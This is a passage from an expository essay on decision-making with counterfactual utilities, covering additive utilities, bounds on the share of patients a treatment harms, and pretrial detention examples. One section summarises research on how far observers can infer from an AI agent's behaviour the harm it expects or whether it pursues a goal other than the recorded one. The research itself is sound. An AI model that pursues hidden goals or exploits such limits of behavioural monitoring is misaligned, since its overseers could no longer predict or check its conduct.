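where k runs over the actions and m(Y) is the intercept at the person's own potential outcomes. The double sum contains only marginal distributions, which a hospital can estimate from its records. The average of the intercept may depend on the joint distribution, but it is the same for every action, so it cancels when we compare two policies. The hospital can therefore find the best policy without knowing how good that policy is. To identify the expected utility of every policy, and not just the differences, it needs a utility that it can write with no intercept.

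For the other direction, we can reuse the two populations of mild patients. One drug saves a quarter of them and kills another quarter, and the other drug is inert. All the survival rates are three quarters, so the data look the same. Let D(y₀, y₁) be the advantage of treating a patient with those potential outcomes over not treating them. The average advantage is

- ½ D(1, 1) + ¼ D(1, 0) + ¼ D(0, 1) for the drug that saves some and kills others,
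- ¾ D(1, 1) + ¼ D(0, 0) for the inert drug.

If the average advantage is identifiable, these must be equal, which means that

D(1, 0) + D(0, 1) = D(1, 1) + D(0, 0).

When this equation holds, we can write the advantage as

D(y₀, y₁) = D(0, 0) + y₀[D(1, 0) − D(0, 0)] + y₁[D(0, 1) − D(0, 0)],

as substituting the four pairs of outcomes confirms. Each term contains at most one potential outcome. The utility of treating is the utility of not treating plus this advantage, so if we take the utility of not treating as the intercept, the whole utility is additive.

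The general proof works the same way. Koch and Imai consider every way of moving probability between combinations of potential outcomes that leaves each outcome's marginal distribution unchanged. An identifiable advantage must have the same average after any such move. By linear algebra, the only advantages that meet this condition are sums of terms that each depend on a single potential outcome.

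With two actions and two outcomes, the equation for D is Li and Pearl's gain equality, applied to the advantages of acting. Koch and Imai show that this equality is necessary for identification as well as sufficient. A fully general counterfactual utility in this case has eight free values, one for each action in each principal stratum. An additive utility has seven, and a standard utility has four. For larger problems, a computer can check whether a proposed utility is additive by solving a system of linear equations, without using data. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of actions.

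### Why unequal weights for killing and saving fail

The equation leaves seven of the eight values free, but it rules out the utilities that motivated much of this literature. The asymmetric utility of Ben-Michael and colleagues satisfies the equation only if g, the gain from saving a patient, equals l, the loss from killing one. So if a doctor counts a death caused by treatment as worse than a death that treatment could have prevented, no trial can determine the average of that doctor's utility. The same is true of harm-penalised utility with any harm aversion above zero, when survival is the outcome.

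The doctor could keep unequal weights by adjusting the other payoffs to balance the equation. Suppose g = 1, l = 3 and the drug is free. The advantages for always survivors and never survivors must then add up to −2. The doctor could achieve this by assigning a loss of 2 to treating someone who would have survived anyway. The average advantage of treating becomes P(Y(1) = 1) − 3P(Y(0) = 1), which is identifiable. For the severe patients in the hospital it is 1/2 − 3/4, or −1/4, so the doctor withholds a drug that would save Farid and harm nobody. This happens because Esther would survive with or without the drug, and this utility counts treating her as two thirds as bad as killing her. It therefore fits poorly with the principle "do no harm", since the drug would not harm her.

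### Two actions give the same choices as standard utility

When there are only two actions, an additive utility also leads to no decision that a standard utility couldn't have produced. To see why, define a standard utility s by

- s(1, y₁) = w₁(1, y₁) − w₁(0, y₁),
- s(0, y₀) = w₀(0, y₀) − w₀(1, y₀).

In words, s is the value of an outcome when the doctor's choice brings it about, minus the value of the same outcome when the doctor passes it up. Subtracting s from the additive utility gives

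u(a, y) − s(a, yₐ) = m(y) + w₀(1, y₀) + w₁(0, y₁)

for both actions. The right-hand side doesn't depend on a, so u and s give treatment the same advantage for every patient, and they rank policies in the same order. Nothing in the derivation requires the outcome to have only two values.

In an example with numbers from one of Koch and Imai's illustrations, a drug costs 0.1 per patient, 45 per cent of patients are responders and the drug would kill 30 per cent. Its average effect on survival is therefore 15 percentage points. If survival is worth 0.5, the drug brings an average gain of 0.075, which is less than its cost, so a doctor with a standard utility withholds it. If the doctor also subtracts 0.25 for regret whenever the patient would have survived under the other action, the gain from treating rises to 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125 and the doctor gives the drug. A doctor who felt no regret but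 valued survival at 0.75 would make the same decision.

The two utilities still differ. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) use additive utilities to assess pretrial decisions. They point out that imposing cash bail on someone who wouldn't have reoffended if released seems worse than imposing it on someone whom only bail stops from reoffending. An additive utility can express that difference, but a standard utility can't, because neither person is rearrested under bail. Yet if the judge can only release people or demand bail, some standard utility would recommend the same policy as the additive one.

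The equivalence also holds only within one population. The term that cancels may have a different average in another city, so an official choosing where to run a programme could get different answers from u and s. Someone who picks the policy with the best worst case over all possible populations could also get different answers.

### Release, supervise or detain

A third action changes the result. In Koch and Imai's main example, a judge can release an arrested person, release them under supervision such as electronic tagging, or detain them until trial. We can number these actions 0, 1 and 2, and let Y be 1 if the person commits no crime before trial. Koch and Imai assume that detention always prevents crime, so Y(2) = 1 for everyone.

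The example uses losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed, so the judge wants the lowest number. A crime adds a loss of 1, supervision adds 0.03, detention adds 0.3 and release adds nothing. The judge also regrets needless severity, so detaining someone adds a loss of r if they would have committed no crime when released, and another r if they would have committed none under supervision. Supervising someone who would have committed no crime when released adds r/10.

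In the example's population, 40 per cent of people would commit no crime if released and 45 per cent would commit none if supervised. The expected losses are:

| Decision | Crime and cost | Regret | Total, r = 0 | Total, r = 0.4 | Total, r = 0.6 |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| Release | 0.60 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Supervise | 0.58 | 0.04r | 0.580 | 0.596 | 0.604 |
| Detain | 0.30 | 0.85r | 0.300 | 0.640 | 0.810 |

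Without regret, the judge has a standard utility and detains everyone. Supervision becomes the best choice when r passes about 0.35, and release when r passes 0.5. All the figures come from marginal distributions, so a court could estimate them from a randomised trial or from complete records of what its judges knew.

A standard utility with a larger fixed loss for detention can replace regret in one population, but it stops working when the population changes. If r is 0.4, fixed losses of 0.64 for detention and 0.046 for supervision give the same three totals. Suppose that in another county only 30 per cent of people would commit no crime under supervision, and everything else is the same. The judge with regret now assigns a total loss of 0.3 + 0.4 × (0.40 + 0.30) = 0.58 to detention, 0.60 to release and about 0.75 to supervision, so detention is best. The judge with the adjusted losses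 still assigns 0.64 to detention and therefore releases everyone.

No other standard utility would match the rankings of the judge with regret in both counties. The crime rates under release and detention are the same in both, so any standard utility that depends only on the decision and its outcome ranks those two options the same way in each county. Of the two, the judge with regret prefers release in the first county and detention in the second, because fewer of the people detained in the second would have been fine under supervision. A court could set different utilities for each county, but it would have to work out the regret to know what to set.

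Koch and Imai show that a standard utility can reproduce an additive one exactly when the value attached to a forgone outcome, compared with the alternative outcome, does not depend on which other action the decision-maker chose. The judge violates this condition in two ways. If someone would have committed no crime when released, the judge regrets detaining them ten times as much as supervising them. And if someone would have committed no crime under supervision, the judge regrets detaining them but not releasing them. A standard utility could represent a judge who felt the same regret about every missed good outcome, whatever the decision.

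Koch and Imai presented a medical version of the example in a 2025 talk. A doctor can give no treatment, a standard treatment or a more invasive experimental one, and regrets using an invasive treatment when a milder option would have kept the patient alive. If a patient would die untreated but survive with either treatment, the doctor regrets choosing the experimental one but not the standard one.

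### Accuracy and difficulty

Koch and Imai interpret additive losses in terms of how accurate a decision is and how difficult it was to get right. Accuracy depends on whether the chosen action led to a good outcome. Difficulty depends on how many of the other actions would have led to one too. When few alternatives would have worked, a success counts for more, and when many would have, it counts for less. The judge's loss from detaining people, with r = 0.4, shows how this works:

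| The person would commit a crime | Share | Milder options that would have worked | Loss from detention |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| under none of the three decisions | 20% | 2 | 1.1 |
| only if released | 25% | 1 | 0.7 |
| only if supervised | 20% | 1 | 0.7 |
| unless detained | 35% | 0 | 0.3 |

Detention is equally accurate in every row, since nobody commits a crime. A standard utility would give all four rows the same loss. The average of the last column is 0.64, as before, and the court can calculate it without knowing the shares in the second column.

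"Difficulty" is a slightly misleading name, because it refers to how many options would have worked, not how hard it was to find one. If only surgery can save a patient who is bleeding internally, just one option works, but any surgeon would know which. The number of options that would have worked is a better measure of how much the decision mattered than of how hard it was to make.

Counting alternatives separately also has the odd effect that detaining someone who would have committed no crime under either milder option adds 2r to the loss. A judge might instead add r once if at least one milder option would have worked. That requires knowing the share of people for whom release or supervision would have worked, which is 65 per cent here. With r = 0.4, the loss from detention would then be 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.56, and the judge would detain everyone instead of supervising them. But the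 data cannot identify this share, which could be anything from 45 to 85 per cent with the same marginal distributions. The additive version replaces it with the sum 40 + 45 = 85 per cent, which the data do determine. One can defend this on the grounds that detention is worse when there were two ways to avoid it, but that is a further moral judgement, and in this example it determines whether the judge detains or supervises everyone.

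Koch and Imai also consider a judge who wants to avoid harming the public. This judge adds a penalty when a released person commits a crime that supervision would have prevented, and another when a supervised person commits a crime they wouldn't have committed if released. Both penalties depend on two potential outcomes of the same person, so this loss is not additive. In the example, 25 per cent of people would commit a crime only if released, but the marginal distributions are compatible with any share from 5 to 45 per cent.

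### When every counterfactual utility becomes additive

When the outcome has two values, assuming monotonicity can remove the restriction. Monotonicity means that the actions can be ordered so that, for every person, each action leads to at least as good an outcome as the one before it. Koch and Imai prove that every counterfactual utility is then additive over the combinations of potential outcomes that the assumption allows.

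With a drug, monotonicity means that treatment never kills anyone who would have lived without it. This leaves three principal strata, whose sizes can be calculated from the survival rates. The share of always survivors is the survival rate without treatment, the share of never survivors is the death rate with treatment, and the share of responders is the difference between the two survival rates. Once the hospital knows these shares, it can calculate the average of any utility. The same reasoning applies to K actions, because monotonicity leaves only K + 1 of the 2ᴷ strata.

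Assuming monotonicity is less helpful than it seems to a doctor who worries about harm. It makes the extra weight on killing a patient identifiable by ruling out that the drug kills anyone, so the weight is multiplied by zero. Monotonicity happens to hold for the severe patients in the hospital. For the mild patients, whose survival rate is three quarters with or without the drug, it would imply that the drug doesn't change whether any patient survives, and so that there are no patients like Carla.

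Monotonicity, the assumption that supervision never causes a crime, is more useful to the judge who minds harming the public. Under this assumption, the share of people who would commit a crime only if released is 45 − 40 = 5 per cent, and the judge can include the penalty for those crimes. In Koch and Imai's example the true share is 25 per cent, because supervision causes crimes among another 20 per cent of people. A judge who wrongly assumed monotonicity would count only a fifth of the crimes that the penalty is meant to cover. A higher crime rate under supervision than under release would refute the assumption, but a lower rate doesn't confirm it.

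### What an additive utility leaves out

Without monotonicity, an additive utility can't rank the inert drug above the one that saves some mild patients and kills as many others, if the two cost the same. Koch and Imai give a starker example with two populations. In the first, half the patients would survive and half would die, whether treated or not. In the second, treatment would save half the patients and kill the rest. An additive utility must lead to the same recommendation for both, even though treating everyone would change nobody's outcome in the first and everybody's in the second. Koch and colleagues prove that additive preferences are those that don't depend on how potential outcomes are paired within a person, and therefore call additive utilities less expressive than fully counterfactual ones.

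Many people would say that harm depends on exactly this information. An additive utility can't give extra weight to deaths that a treatment caused, but it can penalize unnecessary actions. If a judge detains someone needlessly, that person's grievance is about the detention itself, and establishing it requires only one counterfactual fact, that they would have committed no crime if free. Additive utilities therefore suit decisions where the action itself is a burden, such as detention or invasive surgery, better than decisions where the fear is that treatment will kill someone.

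How much the omission matters depends on what "harm" means. Anyone who agrees with Sarvet and Stensrud that "do no harm" demands due care loses little by accepting additivity. An official who wants to cap individual harm, as Scauda and colleagues propose, has to compare each person's potential outcomes and rely on bounds instead.

A lack of identifiability is also an odd reason for a doctor to change their values. The doctor who gives a death caused by treatment three times the weight doesn't stop caring about such deaths after learning that no trial can count them. The theorem does show that outcome data alone can't settle every choice between policies for this doctor, however many patients the hospital records.

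## How far data can show whom an action would harm

A trial's survival rates with and without treatment restrict the share of patients harmed by treatment to a range. A doctor might count a death caused by treatment as three times as bad as a death that treatment could have prevented. If every value in the range leads to the same decision under that weighting, the doctor doesn't need to know the true share.

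### The range that two survival rates allow

Let p₀ be the survival rate without treatment, p₁ the rate with it, and h the share of patients harmed, P(Y(0) = 1, Y(1) = 0). Once we pick a value for h, the survival rates determine the other three principal strata:

| Principal stratum | Share | If survival rises from 50% to 80% |
| :--- | :---: | :---: |
| harmed | h | h |
| always survivor | p₀ − h | 0.5 − h |
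| never survivor | 1 − p₁ − h | 0.2 − h |
| responder | p₁ − p₀ + h | 0.3 + h |

No share can be negative, so

max{0, p₀ − p₁} ≤ h ≤ min{p₀, 1 − p₁}.

Every h between these limits gives four shares that add up to one and reproduce both survival rates. The limits are therefore sharp, meaning that the two rates alone cannot narrow them further. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) credits Gadbury and colleagues with deriving them in 2004. When treatment raises survival from 50 to 80 per cent, h lies between 0 and 0.2.

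Whether that range is narrow enough depends on the doctor's values. Suppose the drug is free, a life saved counts as 1 and a caused death counts as r. By the treatment rule for asymmetric utilities, the expected advantage of treating is 0.3 − (r − 1)h. It is smallest when h is 0.2, and even then it is positive as long as r is below 2.5. A doctor who gives a caused death less than 2.5 times the weight of a life saved should therefore treat, whatever the joint distribution. The figure 2.5 is the death rate without treatment divided by the death rate with it, 50/20. (This shortcut works whenever the two survival rates add up to at least 100 per cent.)

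If r is above 2.5, the trial data can't determine whether the doctor should treat. With r = 3, for example, the doctor should treat only if h is below 0.15, but the data are consistent with both h = 0 and h = 0.2.

In real trials the threshold can be much lower. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, describe a trial of Xigris, a drug for severe sepsis. In the comparison group 31 per cent of patients died within 28 days, and the drug lowered that by 6 percentage points. The threshold is the ratio of the death rates, 31/25, or 1.24. A doctor who thinks a caused death even a quarter worse than a preventable one can't tell from these rates whether to use the drug, since it might have caused the deaths of anywhere from none to 25 per cent of all patients.

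### Narrowing the range with covariates

A hospital that records its patients' features can work out the limits within each group and average them. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that the averaged limits are sharp too. They need no assumption beyond consistency and ignorability. If μ₀(x) and μ₁(x) are the survival rates without and with treatment among patients with covariates x, then

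E[max{0, μ₀(X) − μ₁(X)}] ≤ h ≤ E[min{μ₀(X), 1 − μ₁(X)}].

In the hospital with eight patients, half would survive without the drug and five eighths with it, so the drug could harm up to three eighths of them. Separating mild from severe cases shows that it could harm at most a quarter of each group, and so a quarter overall. The true share is one eighth. Kallus shows that the range of possible shares shrinks to a single value only if, in practically every group, the outcome under at least one action is certain. If every untreated patient in a group dies, for example, treatment can't kill anyone there who would have lived without it.

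Covariates can also raise the lower limit on the share of patients harmed. Suppose half of all patients are young and half are old, and treatment raises survival from 40 to 80 per cent among the young but lowers it from 70 to 60 per cent among the old. Across all patients, survival rises from 55 to 70 per cent, which is compatible with treatment harming no one. But the fall among the old means that treatment must harm at least 10 per cent of them, or 5 per cent of all patients.

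Kallus found that a change with a positive average effect would still have harmed some people in an experiment with unemployed people in France. They received either standard benefits alone or benefits with counselling from a public agency or a private company. The outcome was having a job within six months. Replacing private counselling with public counselling had a slightly positive average effect, so an official might well have made the change. The lower limit on the share harmed was zero without covariates but above zero with them, even after allowing for sampling error. Some people would therefore have found a job with private counselling but not with public counselling. The same held for moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling.

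The analyst has to estimate which groups do worse, and may get some of them wrong. In an experiment, such mistakes make the lower limit too low but not false, because the average loss over any collection of groups can't exceed the average loss over the groups that really lose. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* simplifies the task. It reaches the sharp limits by sorting patients according to which of four outcomes is most probable: surviving with treatment, dying with it, surviving without it or dying without it.

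Even when the lower limit is positive, the data don't show which people are harmed. A positive limit also doesn't change what a doctor with a standard utility would do, because the limit rises above zero only if some recorded group does worse on average with treatment, and that doctor would already withhold treatment from that group. Kallus proves the corresponding result for policies. If a hospital gives each group the treatment with the higher survival rate, it is always possible that nobody would have done better on the other treatment.

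### Assuming how the two outcomes go together

Stronger conclusions need an assumption about the joint distribution of the potential outcomes. The strongest such assumption is monotonicity, which sets h to zero. The French data refute it for all three changes of programme.

Wu and colleagues propose a milder assumption about the correlation ρ between Y(0) and Y(1) among patients with the same covariates. For outcomes with two values, the correlation and the share harmed determine each other:

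h = p₀(1 − p₁) − ρ √(p₀(1 − p₀) p₁(1 − p₁)).

The first term is what the harm would be if the two outcomes were independent. In the example with 50 and 80 per cent, the formula becomes h = 0.1 − 0.2ρ, so the range for h from 0 to 0.2 corresponds to correlations from 0.5 down to −0.5.

Wu and colleagues think that ρ is usually at least zero in medicine, because a patient's unrecorded state of health affects survival with and without treatment. If so, the upper limit on the share of patients harmed would halve to 0.1, and a doctor could treat with any r below 4. An upper limit on ρ would instead raise the minimum share harmed. If experts were sure that ρ was no more than 0.3, treatment would have to harm at least 4 per cent of patients, even though it raises survival by 30 percentage points.

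The assumption seems reasonable for general health, but less so for a specific danger. If a strong immune system cured people of the disease and also made them react violently to the drug, the correlation could be negative, and up to half the harm would go unnoticed.

A structural causal model replaces the range with one number, as Richens and colleagues' model did for treatment 2. The table compares these assumptions for a treatment that raises survival from 50 to 80 per cent:

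| Assumption about the joint distribution | Share harmed | What would refute it |
| :--- | :---: | :--- |
| none | 0 to 0.2 | – |
| monotonicity | 0 | lower survival with treatment in any recorded group |
| correlation of at least zero | 0 to 0.1 | no pair of survival rates |
| independent outcomes | 0.1 | no pair of survival rates |
| full structural model | one value, set by the model | survival rates that differ from the model's |

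Survival rates can't rule out independence, because two independent outcomes can have any survival rates, but they can rule out a more specific claim, such as a correlation above 0.6 in this example. Only knowledge of the disease and the drug can justify any of these assumptions.

### Choosing when a range remains

Suppose the doctor with r = 3 has no such knowledge. Under the harm-penalised utility, leaving patients untreated is worth 0.5 and treating them is worth 0.8 − 2h, which could be anything from 0.4 to 0.8.

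A doctor who compares the worst cases withholds the drug, because the worst case is 0.4 with treatment and 0.5 without it. A doctor who minimizes the largest possible regret gives the drug, because treating everyone could be at most 0.1 worse than withholding, while withholding could be as much as 0.3 worse than treating. According to Sarvet and Stensrud, Ben-Michael and colleagues recommend this minimax-regret rule. In the example, it favours treatment until r reaches 4, just as if the doctor knew that h was 0.1, the middle of its range. A doctor could also assign probabilities to the possible values of h and maximize expected utility. If all values from 0 to 0.2 are equally likely, this doctor also gives the drug.

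Sarvet and Stensrud object that the choice between these rules is arbitrary. Two doctors with the same values and unlimited data could make opposite decisions forever, whereas doctors who share a standard utility would eventually agree. The objection applies even to the doctor who assigns probabilities to h and so stays within ordinary decision theory, because no trial of the two treatments can correct those probabilities within the range.

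A hospital that caps harm has the same problem. Wu and colleagues describe a pessimistic cap, which applies to the upper limit on h, an optimistic cap, which applies to the lower limit, and a mixture of the two. With a cap of 15 per cent, a hospital could not treat everyone in the example under the pessimistic version, but it could under the optimistic version or a mixture that gave the two limits equal weight. Scauda and colleagues' rule is pessimistic in this sense. Without an assumption about the correlation, the optimistic cap excludes no group that benefits on average, because the lower limit for every such group is zero.

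### Ranking outcomes with more than two values

Similar limits exist when the outcome is a quantity, such as length of life. If 90 per cent of patients are alive a month after refusing an operation but only 85 per cent are alive a month after having it, the operation must shorten the lives of at least 5 per cent, even if it lengthens the average life. The largest such gap at any time is the sharp lower limit on the share harmed. Sawant and Stensrud warn that limits for such outcomes tend to be too wide to be useful, and that narrowing them requires strong, untestable assumptions.

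Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Potential Outcome Rankings for Counterfactual Decision Making*, use the joint distribution to rank several actions. They propose finding either the order of the potential outcomes that is most common among individuals or the action that is best for the most individuals, instead of comparing averages.

In one example, eight students can take class A, B or C. Class A has the highest average score, 50, against 49.4 for B and 43.75 for C. But B is the best class for four students, C for three and A for one. The most common ranking of the classes, shared by three students, is C, then B, then A. The choice is therefore A if it is based on average score, B if it is based on which class is best for the most students, and C if it is based on the most common ranking.

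Class A's average depends heavily on one student, who would score 100 there, 5 in B and 0 in C. Each of the other seven would gain 10 or 20 points by moving from A to B. Kawakami and Tian suggest that a conservative person may prefer the action that is most often best. "Conservative" is a strange word for this rule, which would lower one student's score by 95 points because it counts how many people gain and ignores how much they gain or lose.

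To estimate the new criteria, Kawakami and Tian assume rank invariance, which means that each person would hold the same rank in the population under every action. A patient whose result is better than 90 per cent of results with one treatment would also do better than 90 per cent with any other, so the analyst can infer the missing outcomes. This assumption fails for the eight students, since the one who would come top in A would come last in B and C. Without it, the data give only limits on the criteria. In a simulation with three actions, the lower limits were zero even with 3,000 observations of each action.

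A reanalysis of a study of 35 men compared three heart-lung machine systems on a measure of blood clotting. Assuming rank invariance, the system with the highest average was best for an estimated 49 per cent of patients. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 18 to 82 per cent, so the study provides very little information about how often that system was best.

### A drug with the same average effect on women and men

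A trial assigns treatment at random, so it doesn't show what people would have chosen for themselves. Mueller and Pearl (2021) argue in *Personalized Decision Making* that these choices contain information about harm. Suppose 90 per cent of people survive in both arms of a trial. The drug may do nothing, or it may save 10 per cent and kill another 10 per cent. Now suppose a survey of people who were free to choose finds that everyone survived, whether they took the drug or not. The 10 per cent who would die with the drug must all have avoided it, and they survived, so the drug would have killed them. Likewise, the 10 per cent who would die without the drug must all have taken it, and it saved them.

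Their main example is an invented drug for a deadly disease. The table shows how many people survived in a trial and in a later survey of people who made their own choice:

| | Trial, drug | Trial, no drug | Survey, chose drug | Survey, avoided drug |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| Women | 489 of 1,000 (49%) | 210 of 1,000 (21%) | 378 of 1,400 (27%) | 420 of 600 (70%) |
| Men | 490 of 1,000 (49%) | 210 of 1,000 (21%) | 980 of 1,400 (70%) | 420 of 600 (70%) |

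In the trial, the drug raises survival by 28 percentage points among both women and men. The trial results alone are consistent with the drug harming anywhere from 0 to 21 per cent of each group.

We can combine the two sources by assuming that the trial included the same mix of people as the survey, 70 per cent who would choose the drug and 30 per cent who would avoid it. Among women, those who avoid the drug have a 70 per cent chance of surviving without it, so they contribute 0.3 × 70, or 21 percentage points, to the survival rate without the drug. The trial's rate without the drug was also 21 per cent, so no woman who chooses the drug would have survived without it. With the drug, the women who choose it contribute 0.7 × 27, or 18.9 points. The trial's rate with the drug was 48.9 per cent, so the other 30 points must come from the women who avoid it. Since they make up 30 per cent of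 all women, all of them would have survived with the drug.

For men, the calculation without the drug is the same. With it, the men who choose the drug contribute 0.7 × 70, or 49 points, which is again the whole of the trial's rate. None of the men who avoid it would have survived with it. The result is:

| | Share of their sex | Survive with drug | Survive without drug |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: |
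| Women who choose the drug | 70% | 27% | 0% |
| Women who avoid it | 30% | 100% | 70% |
| Men who choose the drug | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Men who avoid it | 30% | 0% | 70% |

The drug harms no women, because those who choose it would all have died without it and those who avoid it would all have survived with it. It saves 28 per cent of women. Among men, it saves 49 per cent and kills 21 per cent. If men's outcomes with and without the drug were independent, it would harm only about 11 per cent of them, so the two outcomes must be negatively correlated. The trial's survival rates alone could not have ruled out independence, but combining them with the survey does.

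Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman can take the drug without hesitation, while a man has reason to worry. They also suggest looking for a marker that identifies the men whom the drug would kill. If doctors withheld the drug from those men, 70 per cent of men would survive instead of 49.

The calculation assumes that people respond to the drug in the same way whether they chose it or the trial assigned it, and that everyone in the survey got the treatment they wanted. The data can sometimes refute these assumptions. In the survey, 1,022 of the 2,000 women (51.1 per cent) chose the drug and died. If the assumptions hold, these women would also have died if everybody had taken the drug, so the trial's death rate with the drug can't be lower than 51.1 per cent. The trial's rate was exactly 51.1 per cent, so if ten more of the women who chose the drug had died, the survey would have contradicted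 the trial.

In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn show that, except in trivial cases, the combined data give exact answers only when the survey and trial figures coincide in this way. Mueller and Pearl say that they adjusted the women's figures to get exact answers. With the same trial and a different survey, Dawid and Senn find only that the rate of harm lies between 0 and 12 per cent.

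### Do the extra data improve the decision?

Dawid and Senn think that using these estimates to decide on treatment would lead to more deaths. A doctor who knows nothing about a man's wishes might give him the drug only if the chance of saving him is more than three times the chance of killing him. These chances are 49 and 21 per cent, so the doctor withholds the drug. If every doctor did the same, 21 per cent of men would survive instead of 49 per cent. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how this could be ethical.

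Sarvet and Stensrud's other point is more damaging, because it doesn't depend on how bad one thinks deaths caused by the drug are. If the doctor can find out what a man would choose, that choice is another covariate. A doctor with a standard utility would give the drug to men who want it and withhold it from men who don't, and 70 per cent would survive. Asking men what they want would therefore save as many as Mueller and Pearl hoped to save with a biological marker. Sarvet and Stensrud prove more generally that the survey improves decisions based on a standard utility exactly when it raises the lower limit on harm. It raises that limit from 0 to 21 per cent for men but leaves it at zero for women, so the doctor should treat women whether or not they would choose the drug.

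Dawid and Senn also doubt that a trial and a survey ever contain the same mix of people. They cite TARGET, a study of osteoarthritis drugs in which some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen. The two parts had nearly identical protocols, but their patients differed at the outset, and even those taking lumiracoxib had different outcomes in the two parts. A trial and a survey of the general public are likely to differ far more.

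Mueller and Pearl accept that a policy-maker may see no difference between an inert drug and one that saves 10 per cent of people and kills another 10 per cent, but they argue that patients would. If both drugs also relieved pain for a while, everyone would be happy to take the inert one. The other would frighten people in mild pain but attract people in unbearable pain who are ready to risk death for a chance of recovery. Sawant and Stensrud dispute another claim they attribute to Mueller and Pearl, that some notions of harm are impossible to express in interventionist terms.

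People could have the preference described in the pain relief example. A patient's chance of survival is 90 per cent with either drug or with none, so the fear makes sense only for someone who minds dying of the drug more than dying of the disease. The survey gives such a person information that the trial doesn't. But the 21 per cent risk is an average for all men, and it applies only to a man who doesn't know what he would choose. A man who wants the drug has no chance of being harmed by it, and a man who doesn't want it has a 70 per cent chance.

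### What an agent's behaviour reveals about the harm it expects

An observer may also want to know how much harm an agent itself expects to cause. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study this question for AI systems. They assume that the system, whatever its internal workings, behaves as if it had a structural causal model of its environment and chose the action with the highest expected utility in that model. The observer sees the circumstances, the decisions and the resulting utility, but not the model.

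One way to connect the model with the data is to assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the environment where the observer has watched the agent. That could be reasonable for a system that learned by trial and error in that environment. The observer also needs data on every decision, so the agent must sometimes have tried the ones it doesn't favour.

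Let utility be 1 or 0. The harm the agent expects from decision d, compared with a default d₀, is the average of max{0, Y(d₀) − Y(d)} in its own model. Because the agent is grounded, its success rates for the two decisions match the real ones, p for d and p₀ for the default. Its beliefs about the joint distribution could be anything compatible with those rates. The harm it expects therefore lies between max{0, p₀ − p} and min{p₀, 1 − p}, the same limits as for a doctor with trial data. (The theorem as printed gives max{0, p + p₀ − 1} and min{p, p₀} instead, which are the limits on the probability that both decisions would turn out well. They can't be right for harm, because a decision that succeeds 90 per cent of the time would then do harm of at least 0.8 compared with itself.)

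If a medical system gives a treatment that raises survival from 50 to 80 per cent, it may expect to harm anywhere from none to a fifth of its patients. Observing more of its choices wouldn't narrow this range, because an agent that maximizes a standard utility makes the same choices whatever harm it expects. By assumption, it picks the decision with the higher success rate, so the lower limit on the harm it expects from that decision is always zero. An observer can therefore never prove from its behaviour that it expects its preferred decision to harm anyone. The choices of an agent known to be averse to harm would reveal more. If its harm aversion λ were 2, giving the treatment would show that it expected to harm less than 15 per cent of its patients.

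Perceived unfairness is even harder to detect. Bellot and colleagues define it as the difference in utility that the agent would expect if a person had belonged to another group, such as another sex. The possible values of this difference always span a range of width one that includes zero, so the agent's behaviour can never rule out that it believes its decisions are fair.

Predictions become weaker still in a new environment. Bellot and colleagues describe two models of a medical system that both fit everything an observer has seen. Suppose the patients take a second drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to the same level. In one model, 80 per cent of patients then do well with the system's treatment and 20 per cent without it. In the other, 40 per cent do well with it and 80 per cent without it. The observer therefore can't tell which treatment the system would choose for these patients.

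Relaxing the assumptions widens the limits. In the same example, the lowest advantage treatment could have in the system's model is −0.40 if the system is grounded, and about −0.55 if its probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total. The agent may also have learned to pursue a goal that differs from the utility the observer records. The observer can still draw some conclusions if the two are closely related, but if their relation is unknown, the agent's past behaviour puts no limit on how strongly it might prefer one decision to another in a new environment.

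## Whether each person has one fixed outcome under each action

A range for the share of patients harmed makes sense only if there is a true share inside it. That requires every patient to have a definite outcome under the action the doctor doesn't take. In the hospital with eight patients, Carla would live without the drug and die with it, and both facts hold before the doctor decides. But survival can depend on chance events that happen later, such as whether a blood clot breaks loose one night. If the drug only changes the odds of such events, Carla may have no fixed outcome in advance, just a probability of surviving with the drug and another without it.

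### Dawid's charge of fatalism

In 2000, Dawid criticized fixed individual outcomes as a form of fatalism, because they imply that each patient's response to either action is settled before anyone acts. Dawid also objected that nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient or check the assumptions researchers make about such pairs, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* adds that the pairs make sense only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics determine the whole future, as Pierre-Simon Laplace believed. Even then, it is hard to account for a doctor who freely decides whether to treat, or for events that happen after the treatment. Predictions would still have to be probabilities, because nobody has the information needed to work out the future.

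In *Comment* (2000), a reply printed with Dawid's article, Judea Pearl conceded that the idea looks "horridly fatalistic" if a person's identity alone determines both outcomes. But in Pearl's models, the outcome depends on the action and on everything else that might affect the person's reaction, including events after the treatment. Carla's row in the table then describes her on one occasion, and her row might be different next week. On this view, outcomes look random only because nobody knows all the circumstances. According to Pearl, the only observations that might conflict with this view come from quantum mechanics.

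This answers the complaint that patients are doomed by their nature. It is less clear that the circumstances also settle what would have happened under the other action. If a surgeon decides not to operate, there may be no fact about how steady the surgeon's hand would have been.

Pearl also denied that claims about unobserved outcomes are untestable. Ohm's law implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been at a different current, even though nobody can pass two currents through the resistor at once. When a headache goes away after an aspirin, Pearl interprets the probability that it would have lasted without the aspirin as a prediction about the same person's next headache. Researchers can test that prediction by following people through many headaches.

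Repeating a trial on the same person shows how stable that person's response is. Suppose that headaches never go away by themselves and that aspirin cures half of them. If aspirin always works for half of the people and never for the rest, the response is a lasting trait. If it works on half of each person's headaches, researchers learn each person's probability of a cure, but not whether aspirin would have cured a particular headache that went untreated. When the outcome is death, they can't repeat the trial on the same person.

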